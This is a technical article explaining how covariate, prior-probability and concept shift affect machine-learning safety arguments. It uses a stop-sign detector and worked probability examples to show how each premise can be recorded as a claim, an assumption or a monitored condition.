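# Dataset Shift in Machine-Learning Safety Arguments: Recording Each Kind as a Claim, an Assumption or a Monitored Condition

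## What dataset shift is and what a safety argument contains

Dataset shift is a difference between the data engineers use to develop and test a machine-learning model and the data the model receives in service. A safety argument is structured reasoning from evidence to the conclusion that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. In many industries, a manufacturer must write one and assessors must accept it before the system goes into use.

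Dataset shift matters to a safety argument because much of the evidence about a machine-learning component consists of test results, and a test result describes how often the model was right on one collection of data. To support a statement about next year's traffic, the argument also needs the premise that the data in service resemble that collection in the respects that affect the result. It is easy to leave this premise unwritten. Writing it down takes some statistics, to express how data can differ, and some safety engineering, to decide whether the premise is a claim, an assumption or a monitored condition.

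### Inputs, correct outputs and three kinds of shift

X denotes an input, such as an email or a camera frame, and Y denotes the correct output, which engineers call the label. An email's label could be "spam" or "wanted mail", and a camera frame's could be "stop sign" or "no stop sign". The label is established independently of the model, so the model's output can differ from it. The joint distribution P(X,Y) assigns a probability to every pairing of an input with a label.

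Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define dataset shift as any difference between the joint distribution in training and the joint distribution in test. By "test" they mean the environment in which the model ends up working, which safety engineers could mistake for the testing done before release. "Development" and "service" are clearer names for the two settings.

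Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y)$$

The first product is how often each input occurs times the probability of each class given that input. The second is how often each class occurs times the probability of each input within that class. Both are always mathematically valid, but which is more natural depends on whether the input causes the class or the reverse. In Moreno-Torres and colleagues' examples, a card user's behaviour (X) determines whether there is fraud (Y), while a disease (Y) produces the symptoms (X) used to diagnose it.

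Covariate shift is a change in P(X) that leaves P(Y|X) unchanged. Storkey's opening chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009) gives the example of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk for a person with given habits. The model's accuracy can still change under covariate shift, even though the correct answer for each input does not. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, mention a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night. The model may be much worse at finding pedestrians in the dark, although the correct label for them is the same.

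Prior-probability shift, also called label shift, is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) gives the example of two hospitals with different rates of a disease whose symptoms look the same in both.

Concept shift is a change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. In the pure case P(Y|X) changes and P(X) does not. The same healthcare paper's example is a revised treatment protocol, after which patients with the same recorded features have different outcomes. (Usage varies: *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) applies "label shift" to a change in the labels while the inputs stay the same, which is closer to concept shift as defined here.)

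The table compares all three using an invented spam filter that checks only whether a message contains the word "discount". Each row describes 1,000 messages.

| | "discount", spam | "discount", wanted | no "discount", spam | no "discount", wanted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 300 | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Covariate shift | 525 | 175 | 100 | 200 |
| Prior-probability shift | 60 | 180 | 40 | 720 |
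| Concept shift | 100 | 300 | 200 | 400 |

In development, 75% of the messages with the word are spam, as are a third of the messages without it. Under the covariate shift, the word appears in 700 messages instead of 400, but both proportions stay the same. Under the prior-probability shift, spam drops from half of all mail to a tenth. The word still appears in 60% of spam and 20% of wanted mail, so P(X|Y) is unchanged. But only 25% of the messages with the word are now spam (60 out of 240), so P(Y|X) has changed. This is why the definition of prior-probability shift holds P(X|Y) fixed and not P(Y|X).

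In the last row, the recipients have come to like shop offers and now want 200 messages that they used to report as spam. A message with the word is spam 25% of the time, just as under the prior-probability shift, but this concept shift is much harder to notice. Counting words would reveal the prior-probability shift, because the word's frequency falls from 40% to 24%, but not the concept shift, which leaves the frequency at 40%.

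The table also shows why a shift is different from a harmful shift, which is one that raises the rate of unsafe errors. Suppose the filter deletes every message with the word. Its errors per 1,000 messages, in row order, are 300, 275, 220 and 500, so two of the three shifts reduce total errors. But the number of wanted messages it deletes rises from 100 to 175, 180 and 300, so all three shifts are harmful if deleting a wanted message is the unsafe error.

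The kind of shift matters for repair as well as for detection. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports experiments on systems that answer a query only when they are confident enough and otherwise abstain. When queries outside the system's scope rose to 30% of the traffic, a prior-probability shift, the precision of the old policy fell to 0.753. Reweighting the data to the true class frequencies brought it back to 0.935, though the system then answered only 45.5% of queries. Reweighting by input frequency could not correct a change in P(Y|X) with P(X) fixed, because the input distribution had not changed. Recalibrating on newly labelled data helped at a mild severity of 5% but roughly halved coverage. At 10%, the recalibrated system abstained on every query.

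### The elements of a safety argument

Most of what follows uses one example, the safety argument in Hawkins (2025), *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, written for the British standards body BSI. The argument is for a component that finds traffic signs in the camera frames of an autonomous vehicle. Its first safety requirement, SR1, is that the component shall correctly detect stop signs on the vehicle's planned path in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres. The vehicle is for British roads, but the dataset of about 52,000 images, in 43 classes of sign, comes from Germany. The developers removed the signs that do not apply in the UK.

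A claim is a true-or-false statement that the argument is meant to support. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) uses a stricter ISO definition, which requires the statement to limit the values of an unambiguously defined property. "The detector is robust" does not meet this definition, but SR1 comes close if it is reworded from a requirement into a statement of fact. Narrower claims support broader ones, and evidence, such as a report of test results, supports the narrowest.

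Engineers often draw this structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) calls a claim a goal and a reference to evidence a solution. It also has symbols for context, meaning information that fixes the scope of a claim or the sense of its terms, and for an assumption, which it defines as "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The argument relies on that statement and openly offers no support for it. An assumption attached to a claim also applies to everything underneath that claim, so much of an argument can depend on a single assumption near the top of the diagram.

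For example, Hawkins explains that to derive a distance like the 80 metres in SR1, engineers have to assume a maximum speed for the vehicle and worst-case braking on a bad road. If the vehicle exceeds that speed, it can run the stop sign even if the detector meets SR1.

GSN's core has six elements (the other two are the strategy, which describes an inference, and the justification, which gives a reason for a choice). None of them is specific to a premise that somebody keeps checking after release. Such a premise is a monitored condition. The operator checks it in service against a threshold, and the engineers fix both the threshold and the response in advance. The idea is fairly common in the literature, even where the term isn't used. Hodge and colleagues want deployment to include monitoring of whether design-time assumptions still hold and a strategy for responding to alerts. *A Subjective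 Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) is motivated by the need to keep confidence in an argument up to date as the environment changes. The stop-sign detector already has something close to a monitored condition. Its pre-processing stage may reject frames that are too dark or too noisy, and a rejection could put the vehicle into a safe state. This would be a monitored condition if the engineers set numerical limits for darkness and noise and specified a definite response to a rejection.

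The most important piece of context is usually the operational design domain (ODD), the written description of the conditions in which the system is meant to operate. For a road vehicle, these include road type, weather and light. Safety claims hold only within the ODD. Hodge and colleagues use traffic signs to distinguish two situations that are easy to confuse. A Chinese sign is outside the ODD of a vehicle for the European market, so the safety argument does not cover it. The argument does cover a rare European sign with only a handful of training images, because that sign is inside the ODD, even though the model may never have learned it.

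### Safety arguments and confidence arguments

Everything so far concerns whether the system is safe. In *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments*, Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues (2011) proposed using a separate document to address how much confidence the safety argument deserves. (Richard Hawkins later wrote the BSI example.) They complained that people writing safety cases included anything that might bear on safety, producing large, rambling arguments in which weak points were hard to see.

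In their scheme, the safety argument contains only claims about the system and its hazards, and the evidence for those claims. A separate confidence argument justifies the steps in the safety argument. It attaches at marked places called "assurance claim points". There are three kinds, which occur where some claims support another, where context or an assumption enters the argument, and where evidence supports a claim. For the stop-sign detector, the test result belongs to the safety argument. The fact that people outside the development team put together the verification data belongs to the confidence argument, because it is only a reason to trust the test result.

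An assurance deficit, in the same paper, is any gap in knowledge that prevents total confidence. One example is not knowing how well a detection rate measured on German images holds up on British roads. Evidence that filled the gap might support the claim or refute it, so a deficit is not a known fault. Hawkins and colleagues offer four ways to reduce a deficit: change the design, restrict how people use the system, add an independent line of argument, or collect more evidence. They accept that some deficits will always remain. To tolerate one, a safety argument's author has to show that contrary evidence probably does not exist, or that it would barely weaken the rest of the argument if it did.

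Their example is an insulin pump whose safety argument relies on a design document. A patient might alter the pump so that the document no longer describes it. They tolerate this deficit because nobody has reported such tampering and the pump's internal consistency checks would very probably reveal it. Dataset shift is the same kind of problem, because the argument relies on evidence that may no longer describe current conditions.

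### The safety contract, and the gap between two failure rates

Burton and Herd give a formula in which the two vocabularies come together. They treat the safety of a machine-learning component as a contract:

$$\forall i \in I.\; A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i))$$

For every input i that meets the assumptions A, the output of the model M must meet the guarantees G. The assumptions cover the ODD and the surrounding system, for instance the quality of the sensor readings. The guarantees are the safety requirements.

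No realistic model keeps such a contract on every input, so they relax it to a probability:

$$\frac{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i) \wedge G(i,M(i))} P_{ODD}(i)}{\sum_{i \in I,\; A(i)} P_{ODD}(i)} \;\geq\; AC$$

Here P_ODD(i) is the probability that input i occurs in the operational design domain, and AC is the acceptance criterion. A large enough share of the inputs that meet the assumptions, weighted by how often they occur in service, must get an output that meets the guarantees. For SR1, the sums run over frames with a stop sign on the planned path within 80 metres, and AC is 0.95.

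Nobody can compute the left-hand side, because nobody knows P_ODD for something as varied as road traffic. What engineers can compute is a failure rate on samples j:

$$\lambda_M = \frac{\#\{j \in I : A(j) \wedge \neg G(j,M(j))\}}{\#\{j \in I : A(j)\}}$$

If 1 − λ_M is at least AC, they infer that the component is acceptably safe. But the formula for λ_M weights all samples equally, so a sample showing a rare hailstorm counts as much as one showing an ordinary afternoon. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022), which gives an earlier version of the same formulas, concludes that test inputs should reflect the distribution expected in the ODD.

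Suppose the detector finds the stop sign in 97% of clear frames and 80% of foggy ones, and a tenth of the test frames are foggy. The measured rate is 0.9 × 97% + 0.1 × 80% = 95.3%, which satisfies SR1. If the vehicle then goes to a region where a quarter of the frames are foggy, the rate falls to 0.75 × 97% + 0.25 × 80% = 92.75%, which does not satisfy SR1, even though the detector and its performance in each kind of weather are unchanged.

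Treating the sample rate as the service rate therefore relies on premises about the world, including premises about shift. One such premise is that the samples contain each kind of input in the same proportions as in service, or have been reweighted to match. Covariate shift, such as the fog, violates this premise. Prior-probability shift can violate it too, but the effect may not show up in SR1. SR1 counts only frames that contain a stop sign, so a road with twice as many stop signs of the same appearance doesn't change the 95%. It does double the number of misses per 1,000 miles, and the 95% was derived from a limit on that number.

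The argument also depends on "correct" meaning the same thing in service as it did to the people who labelled the test data. Suppose the authorities amend the regulations so that a sign already on the roads has the force of a stop sign, and such signs then account for 4% of the frames in which SR1 requires a detection. The detector misses them, and its detection rate falls from 95.3% to about 91.5%. This change in what counts as correct is called concept shift. The formula's P_ODD describes only inputs, so even an engineer who knew it exactly and monitored it continuously would not learn of the change from it.

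Both rates exclude inputs that violate the assumptions A, so a component can satisfy the acceptance condition and still behave badly on every such input. Whether that is tolerable depends on how often these inputs arrive and whether anything in the vehicle detects them, which the formula does not account for.

Burton and Herd add one more substitution, which is unrelated to shift but occurs at the same point in the argument. Testers often cannot measure G directly, so they measure a related property instead. In the BSI example, that property is mean average precision, a composite score for object detectors, which must be at least 0.90. The link from that score to the safety requirements needs its own justification.

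They call the unknown difference between the estimated and actual rates the "assurance gap", and they expect engineers to close it with a mixture of statistics and qualitative reasoning. Statistics alone cannot close it. If the frames are independent, the 95% confidence interval around the measured 95.3% is about ±1.3 percentage points with 1,000 frames and ±0.13 points with 100,000, but the rate in the foggy region is 92.75% in both cases. The interval measures how well the sample represents the distribution it came from, not whether the system will encounter that distribution in service.

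One way to make the gap more manageable is to replace the single figure with a separate one for each situation. *CUBICS* (2026) proposes a contract for each situation a component may meet, with its own assumptions and probabilistic guarantees about failures, and combines the results according to how often each situation occurs. In the fog example, the argument would record 97% and 80% as two guarantees and the share of foggy frames as a separate quantity, which the operator could keep measuring after release. A change in the weather would then alter only that share and leave the test evidence intact. This would not help with the amended regulations, because they change what the two percentages measure.

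## Deciding which class a change belongs to

The fog and the amended regulations were easy to classify because each example stated which probabilities changed. The writer of a safety argument usually starts from an event, such as a new camera or a move to another city, and has to work out which probabilities it changes. Starting from a difference in the data can lead to the wrong correction. In an invented case in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, a model that predicts sepsis works at one hospital and fails at another. Investigators see that the inputs have a different distribution at the second hospital and reweight the data by input frequency, the standard correction for covariate shift. This hardly helps, because the second hospital has different monitoring equipment, which produces different readings for the same patient. The right remedy is to recalibrate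 the measurements.

### A procedure in four steps

1. Name what changes in the world, in words that a road engineer or a doctor would use, and say what X and Y are.
2. Decide whether the inputs cause the output or the output causes the inputs.
3. State which probabilities stay fixed, and give a reason.
4. Choose the class that keeps those probabilities fixed.

Suppose the authorities put up many more stop signs on the roads a vehicle already uses. X is a camera frame and Y is whether it contains a stop sign. A sign at the roadside produces the image, so the output causes the input. The new signs have the same design as the old ones and stand in similar places, so P(X|Y) stays fixed and the change is a prior-probability shift.

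Step 3 takes the most judgement. If the vehicle had instead moved to a town with more stop signs, the frames without a stop sign would also look different (more shopfronts, more brake lights), so P(X|Y) would change.

Step 2 can be hard because the answer depends on where the labels come from. Moreno-Torres and colleagues say that in medical diagnosis the output usually causes the inputs. But *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) uses predicting labels from medical images as an example of inputs causing the output. Both can be right, because a tumour causes what appears on a scan, but if a radiologist chooses the label by looking at the scan, the scan causes the label. Likewise, a stop-sign label taken from a map of installed signs does not depend on the image, whereas an annotator's label does. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) accordingly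 lists changes in annotation policy or annotators' experience under tasks in which the image causes the label.

Sometimes the shift comes from how the team collected its data, even though the world has not changed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues treat this as a cause of shift, not a separate class. Selection by input alone can produce covariate shift, selection by class alone can produce prior-probability shift, and selection by both can produce any of the three classes. The developers of the stop-sign detector selected by class when they removed the German signs that do not apply in the UK.

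### Causal direction in the original definitions

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift only for problems where X causes Y, and prior-probability shift only for problems where Y causes X. They define concept shift for both kinds of problem, but differently for each.

| Causal direction | What changes | What stays fixed | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Covariate shift |
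| X causes Y | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | Concept shift |
| Y causes X | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Prior-probability shift |
| Y causes X | $P(X \mid Y)$ | $P(Y)$ | Concept shift |

In the last row, the classes are as common as before but look different.

Storkey's chapter in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* explains why the direction of causation matters. As long as nothing changes, a model of P(Y|X) can predict well whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so good test results do not show that X causes Y. If Y causes X, a change in how common the classes are also changes P(Y|X), as in the spam example, and the model becomes out of date.

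These definitions are awkward for cameras. Fog changes how stop signs look but not how many there are, so if the sign causes the image, fog is a concept shift. Without the causal condition, fog is a covariate shift as long as the sign is visible, because a pale stop sign is still a stop sign and P(Y|X) stays the same. But in fog so thick that the whole frame is grey, the probability that a grey frame contains a stop sign depends on how often fog hides one. That changes P(Y|X), so thick fog is a concept shift under either definition. The definition without the causal condition is probably better for a safety argument, because a developer and a reviewer who disagree about causal direction can still agree on whether the correct answers have changed.

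The table leaves out changes that keep neither probability in a row fixed. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought these changes were rare and, for the time being, impossible to solve, but *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* calls them "more common than not" in healthcare. An engineer can often split such a change into parts and classify each one. For example, the move to a town splits into more stop signs and different backgrounds.

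### One change that looks like three

The procedure relies on what stays fixed because a single event usually changes several probabilities at once. To see this in numbers, reduce each camera frame to one fact: X=1 if it contains a large red patch. Y=1 if it contains a stop sign. The patch appears in 80% of frames with a stop sign and 20% of frames without one. Now let the share of frames with a stop sign rise from 10% to 30%, while everything looks the same as before. The share of frames with a red patch goes from

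$$P(X=1) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.26$$

to

$$P(X=1) = 0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$$

and the probability that a frame with a red patch contains a stop sign goes from

$$P(Y=1 \mid X=1) = \frac{0.08}{0.26} \approx 0.31 \quad \text{to} \quad \frac{0.24}{0.38} \approx 0.63$$

An analyst who counted red patches would see P(X) change and might report a covariate shift. Another who labelled a sample of the red-patch frames would see P(Y|X) double and might report a concept shift. Only the 80% and the 20% have stayed the same, which makes this a prior-probability shift. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) classifies shifts purely by which quantity changes, so under its scheme this one event is a label shift, a covariate shift and a concept shift.

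P(Y|X) changes here because a red patch is ambiguous. If every input had only one possible label, P(Y|X) would be 0 or 1 before and after the event, which would then meet the definitions of both prior-probability shift and covariate shift. Clear camera frames come close to this. Causal direction is then a reasonable tie-breaker. If signs cause images, the number of signs is the quantity to track.

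### Unlabelled data cannot settle the class

Now suppose the operator has no labels and knows only that the share of frames with a red patch has risen from 26% to 38%. More stop signs would explain this, but so would other changes. The table shows three possible explanations, with counts per 1,000 frames, assuming a crude detector that reports a stop sign whenever it finds a red patch.

| | Red patches | Stop signs | Missed signs | False alarms |
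|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 260 | 100 | 20 | 180 |
| Prior-probability shift: more stop signs | 380 | 300 | 60 | 140 |
| Covariate shift: more red patches, each as likely as before to be a stop sign | 380 | 134 | 17 | 263 |
| Concept shift: more red shopfronts, same number of stop signs | 380 | 100 | 20 | 300 |

The input data are identical in the last three rows, but the number of missed signs triples in one and stays the same or falls slightly in the other two. More generally, Tasche (2023) states in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* that unlabelled data cannot distinguish between joint distributions with the same distribution of inputs. Tasche assumes that the input distribution is known perfectly, so a longer log of camera frames would not help.

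It does help to assume that P(X|Y) is fixed, because then, as *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (2026) points out, a change in P(X) must come from a change in P(Y). With the 80% and 20% fixed, the share of frames with a stop sign is (0.38 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.3. But the same calculation also gives 0.3 for the red shopfronts, where the true share is 0.1. Because the result depends on the assumption being true, the safety argument should state the assumption and give a reason for it.

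*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that correcting for label shift when the cause is covariate shift may drastically worsen a model's calibration (the match between its stated confidence and how often it is right). It also presents a tool that sorts shifts in medical images into changes of prevalence, covariate shifts and mixtures of the two, and reports accurate results on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal images. This does not contradict Tasche, because the tool chooses only among these three categories, which do not include concept shift.

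The problem remains if a change is allowed to be a mixture of classes. Tasche (2026), in *Factorizable joint shift revisited*, studies label shift followed by covariate shift and notes that the input distribution alone does not determine how much of each has occurred.

A modest number of labels from service is much more useful. Under the three explanations, 63%, 31% and 21% of red-patch frames contain a stop sign. Labels for 100 such frames would easily distinguish the first explanation from the other two, and labels for a few hundred would usually distinguish the second from the third. Storkey's chapter makes the same recommendation in general terms and considers it negligent not to check a model in its real environment before wide use, where such a check is possible.

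### Inputs that never occurred in development

To say that P(Y|X) has not changed, a team needs a value from development to compare it with. Suppose 5% of frames in service show a kind of electronic stop sign that did not exist when the team collected its data. Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, explain that a conditional probability is arbitrary for inputs that have zero probability, such as these signs in development, because any value is consistent with the rest of the distribution. They call this situation support mismatch, where the support is roughly the set of inputs that can occur.

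One measure of concept shift is the average difference between the old and new correct answers over the inputs in service. If the other 95% of frames keep the same labels, this measure could be anything from 0 to 0.05, depending on the arbitrary value chosen for the electronic signs. The definition of covariate shift has a similar weakness. Tasche defines it as a change where one function gives the label probabilities in both settings, for whatever inputs occur in each. If the two settings have no inputs in common, such a function always exists, so every change is a covariate shift. To rule this out, Tasche assumes for most of the paper that nothing with zero probability in development occurs in service, and concedes that this is "a rather strong assumption".

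Chen and Xia match inputs in service with nearby inputs from development, choosing the pairs that minimise total distance, and compare the labels within each pair. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) extends this work and estimates both kinds of shift from labelled samples. The result is well defined, but it depends on the distance measure. For example, two road signs with similar pixels can have opposite meanings.

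In a safety argument, the engineer can often decide the class more simply, using a source outside the data. If regulations give an electronic stop sign the same force as a painted one, its correct label is known, and the engineer can treat its arrival as a covariate shift. The engineer should then cite the regulation as the reason, because the development data contain no evidence about the new sign's label. They also contain no evidence about whether the detector recognises the sign. If nothing outside the data settles the label, the engineer should record the change as "unclassified".

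### Variables that nobody recorded

SR1 concerns stop signs on the vehicle's planned path, and an image of a sign does not always show which road it applies to. Suppose that on ordinary streets 90% of visible stop signs are on the planned path, but on streets with a parallel service road only 40% are. In development, 80% of the frames with a visible stop sign come from ordinary streets and the rest from streets with a service road, so the probability that a visible sign is on the path is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80. In service, half of these frames come from each kind of street, and the probability falls to 0.65.

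If nobody recorded the street layout, this looks like a concept shift, because frames that look the same now have a different probability of being relevant. If the inputs include the layout, perhaps from a map, this is a covariate shift, because the 90% and 40% figures are unchanged and only the mix of streets is different.

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, give a medical example. Patients with severe disease are more likely to receive a treatment and less likely to recover. If the mix of severity changes, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes too, even though the treatment works as well as before at each level of severity. Reddy and colleagues show that when an unrecorded variable influences both X and Y, a change in it can alter P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) at once. In one of their simulations, a model that used X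 alone learned a negative relationship between X and Y, although Y rose with X in every environment. Adding summary statistics for each environment corrected the direction, so even an indirect record of the missing variable can help.

A change in P(Y|X) therefore needs further investigation. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* lists three possible causes: the mechanism itself changed, a hidden variable changed, or selection distorted the data. These causes look the same statistically but need different remedies. Before labelling the change "concept shift", an engineer should ask whether recording another variable would make it disappear.

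Recording another variable does not turn every concept shift into a covariate shift. For the amended traffic regulations, recording the date would give a support mismatch instead, because dates after the amendment had zero probability in development.

### When one word means two things

Even when a change has been classified carefully, the name of its class may mislead the next reader. Hodge and colleagues, in their October 2025 review, define label shift in the usual way, with P(X|Y) fixed, but illustrate it with the arrival of a new label class, which has no P(X|Y) in development to hold fixed. They also list under covariate shift a software module that assumes Celsius when the system assumes Fahrenheit. A reading of 30 means a warm day in Celsius and frost in Fahrenheit, so the probability of ice given that reading changes, but the definition they quote requires P(Y|X) to stay the same.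 Storkey calls a change of units "domain shift".

Papers use "semantic shift" in at least three ways. Hodge and colleagues use it for label shift and concept shift together. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) uses it for any change in P(Y). *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it only for new classes, which it keeps separate from label shift. Barboza and colleagues use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, but the term can also mean only a change in P(Y|X).

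A single event can also have several names. A hospital's new scanner causes a change that *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) calls a covariate shift, *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* calls an "anti-causal features shift", and *Causality matters in medical imaging* calls an "acquisition shift". It is a domain shift in Storkey's terms, and it would be a concept shift in those of Moreno-Torres and colleagues if the disease causes the image.

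In a safety argument, such differences can hide a gap. Suppose a developer writes that the operator monitors label shift by counting how often the detector reports each of its 43 classes of sign. The developer means changes in how common the known signs are, but the reviewer thinks label shift includes new classes and accepts the sentence as covering new signs. When a new sign appears, the detector either misses it or reports it as one of the 43, and the counts barely change. Neither person records the gap, because each believes the other has dealt with it. "We monitor concept drift" is even more dangerous if the developer means a monitor on the inputs and the reviewer takes it to cover amended regulations, which such a monitor can miss entirely.

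Citing a standard paper does not remove the ambiguity. Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried to standardize the terminology, but their closing summary describes prior-probability shift as a change in P(Y) with P(Y|X) fixed, which contradicts their definition. Under that summary, the extra stop signs would not count as prior-probability shift, because P(Y|X) rose from 0.31 to 0.63.

It is safer to write out the results of the four steps and put the name of the class last. For the extra stop signs, the entry could read: "The authorities install more stop signs on existing routes. X is the camera frame; Y is whether it contains a stop sign, according to the map of installed signs. The sign causes the image. P(Y) changes. P(X|Y) stays fixed, because the new signs have the same design and similar positions. No new kinds of sign appear. This is prior-probability shift." A reviewer who uses "prior-probability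 shift" differently can still see what the developer is relying on and challenge the claim about the signs' positions.

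## Choosing between a claim, an assumption and a monitored condition

The entry for the extra stop signs relies on the premise that the new signs look like the old ones and stand in similar places. It does not record whether the developer has evidence for this, has accepted the highway authority's word, or expects the operator to keep checking. Somebody has to choose among these three options for every such premise, and asking the questions in a fixed order makes the choice easier.

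### The procedure

1. Write the inference from the test result to service in one sentence.
2. List every premise about distributions that the inference needs.
3. For each premise, ask whether evidence available before release can support it. If so, write a claim.
4. Ask whether the premise depends on something outside the developer's control, so that the developer has to accept it. If so, write an assumption.
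5. Ask whether a failure of the premise in service would show in time to act. If so, write a monitored condition.
6. Record the remaining doubt as an assurance deficit.

The answer to more than one of the three questions can be yes, so the writer should ask all of them about every premise.

For SR1, the inference could read: "The detector found the stop sign in 95.3% of the test frames, so it will find it in at least 95% of such frames on the planned British routes next year." This needs at least five premises:

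- Fog is not much more common on the routes than in the test frames.
- In each kind of weather, the detector does as well on British frames as on the German test frames.
- The vehicle's camera produces images like those in the test data.
- The law gives the force of a stop sign to the same signs as the labelling instructions do.
- The test frames include every kind of scene that affects detection.

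It helps to word a premise as weakly as the inference allows. Nobody can show that the weather in service will have the same distribution as in the test data, but SR1 doesn't need that. With the earlier detection rates of 97% in clear frames and 80% in foggy ones, and f as the share of foggy frames, SR1 holds as long as

$$0.97(1-f) + 0.80f \geq 0.95, \quad \text{or} \quad f \leq \frac{0.02}{0.17} \approx 11.8\%$$

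The premise is now that at most 11.8% of the frames with a stop sign are foggy. Camera logs from the planned routes can support that before release, so it can be a claim.

By contrast, the developer has to assume the premise about the law, because the authorities decide next year's regulations and no test can show what they will be. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote a set of argument templates, define an assumption as any claim made in the argument without justification. This definition is too broad to use for choosing between a claim and an assumption. If a developer asserted without evidence that the detector works as well on British frames, that would count as an assumption, even though the developer could have tested it by driving the routes and labelling some frames. That premise is better treated as a claim with missing evidence.

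Step 5 asks whether a failure would show "in time" because, as *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out, detecting an anomaly is useless if the response comes after safe intervention has become impossible. The same paper lists what a monitored condition should specify: the assumption or constraint, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and the authority who confirms or resolves the event. For the fog, the entry could be:

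> The premise is that at most 11.8% of frames with a stop sign are foggy. The signal is the share of foggy frames in the last 30 days of camera logs, recalculated daily. If the signal crosses the 11% threshold, the operator withdraws the vehicle from the foggiest routes within 24 hours, on the authority of its safety manager.

The premise in this entry is about frames with a stop sign, but the operator counts fog in all frames because nobody has labelled the frames from service. If stop signs are more common on the foggy routes, the count will be too low. This mismatch is a deficit and belongs in the record next to the monitored condition.

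The seriousness of each deficit is also worth recording. Burton and Herd call uncertainty mild if there is enough information for a precise judgement, severe if there is only enough for a partial or imprecise one, and ignorance if there is too little for any. The fog deficit is mild if the developer has labelled enough frames from the routes to compare fog near stop signs with fog elsewhere. Uncertainty about scenes that nobody has thought of is usually ignorance.

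### One premise in two forms

The fog premise appears twice, as a claim at release and as a monitored condition afterwards. The claim is that 9% of the frames logged on the planned routes in the year before release were foggy. This will still be true in five years, but by then it may be weak evidence of current conditions. The monitored condition is about the present and can fail on any day.

The two forms should share an identifier, so that anyone responding to an alarm can go directly to the claim it affects. This link is often missing in practice. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) finds that work on run-time assurance generally lacks strong links to the verification results from before release.

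The link matters because a monitored condition has premises of its own. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) warns that a shift may leave operation safe for the moment and still invalidate the calibration behind a run-time threshold. The 11.8% limit, for example, depends on detection rates of 97% in clear weather and 80% in fog. If a new camera lowers the clear-weather rate to 96%, the limit falls to 0.01/0.16, or about 6.3%. With 9% of frames foggy, the detector would then violate SR1, but the fog monitor, still set to 11.8%, would not raise an alarm.

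The table gives specimen entries for each kind of shift and for domain incompleteness, meaning conditions that the ODD description leaves out.

| Kind of change | Specimen claim | Specimen assumption | Quantity to monitor | Usual residual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | In the past year, at most 10% of frames logged on the planned routes were foggy. | The operator will not add routes without telling the developer. | Share of foggy frames | Changes in features of the input that nobody chose to measure |
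| Prior-probability shift | The planned routes have no more stop signs per 1,000 miles than the developers used in deriving SR1. | New stop signs will have the same design as the old ones and stand in similar places. | Stop signs per 1,000 miles, from a current map | Errors in the map, and changes in appearance that accompany the change in number |
| Concept shift | The labels in the test data agree with the regulations in force at release. | The authorities will announce any change in a sign's meaning before it takes effect. | Amendments to the regulations, and the detector's errors on newly labelled frames | Changes that no document announces, until the next labelling round |
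| Domain incompleteness | The ODD description covers every type of road on the planned routes. | Contractors will use only approved signs at roadworks. | Frames and incidents that do not fit the ODD description | Conditions that nobody has thought of and that look normal to the monitor |

### Where each form goes in Burton and Herd's argument

Burton and Herd provide a general argument structure for a component trained on labelled examples. The top claim, G1, is that the component keeps its safety contract. They attach two assumptions about the inputs to G1. A1 covers the operating environment, including which objects matter and how they are distributed, and A2 covers the surrounding system. The premise about the law belongs in A1 and the premise about the camera in A2.

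Claims about conditions at release belong lower in the argument. G2.1 is the claim that the input domain is well enough defined, so a writer has to deal with an incomplete ODD there. Suitable evidence includes a standard vocabulary for describing road scenes, a list of conditions known to cause errors, and observations from the road. G3.1 is the claim that the datasets are a suitable selection from the input domain. The fog claim belongs there, as does any evidence that German images can stand in for British ones, since Burton and Herd mention geographical differences under this claim. G3.2 concerns the accuracy of the labels, so a claim that they agree with current law fits there.

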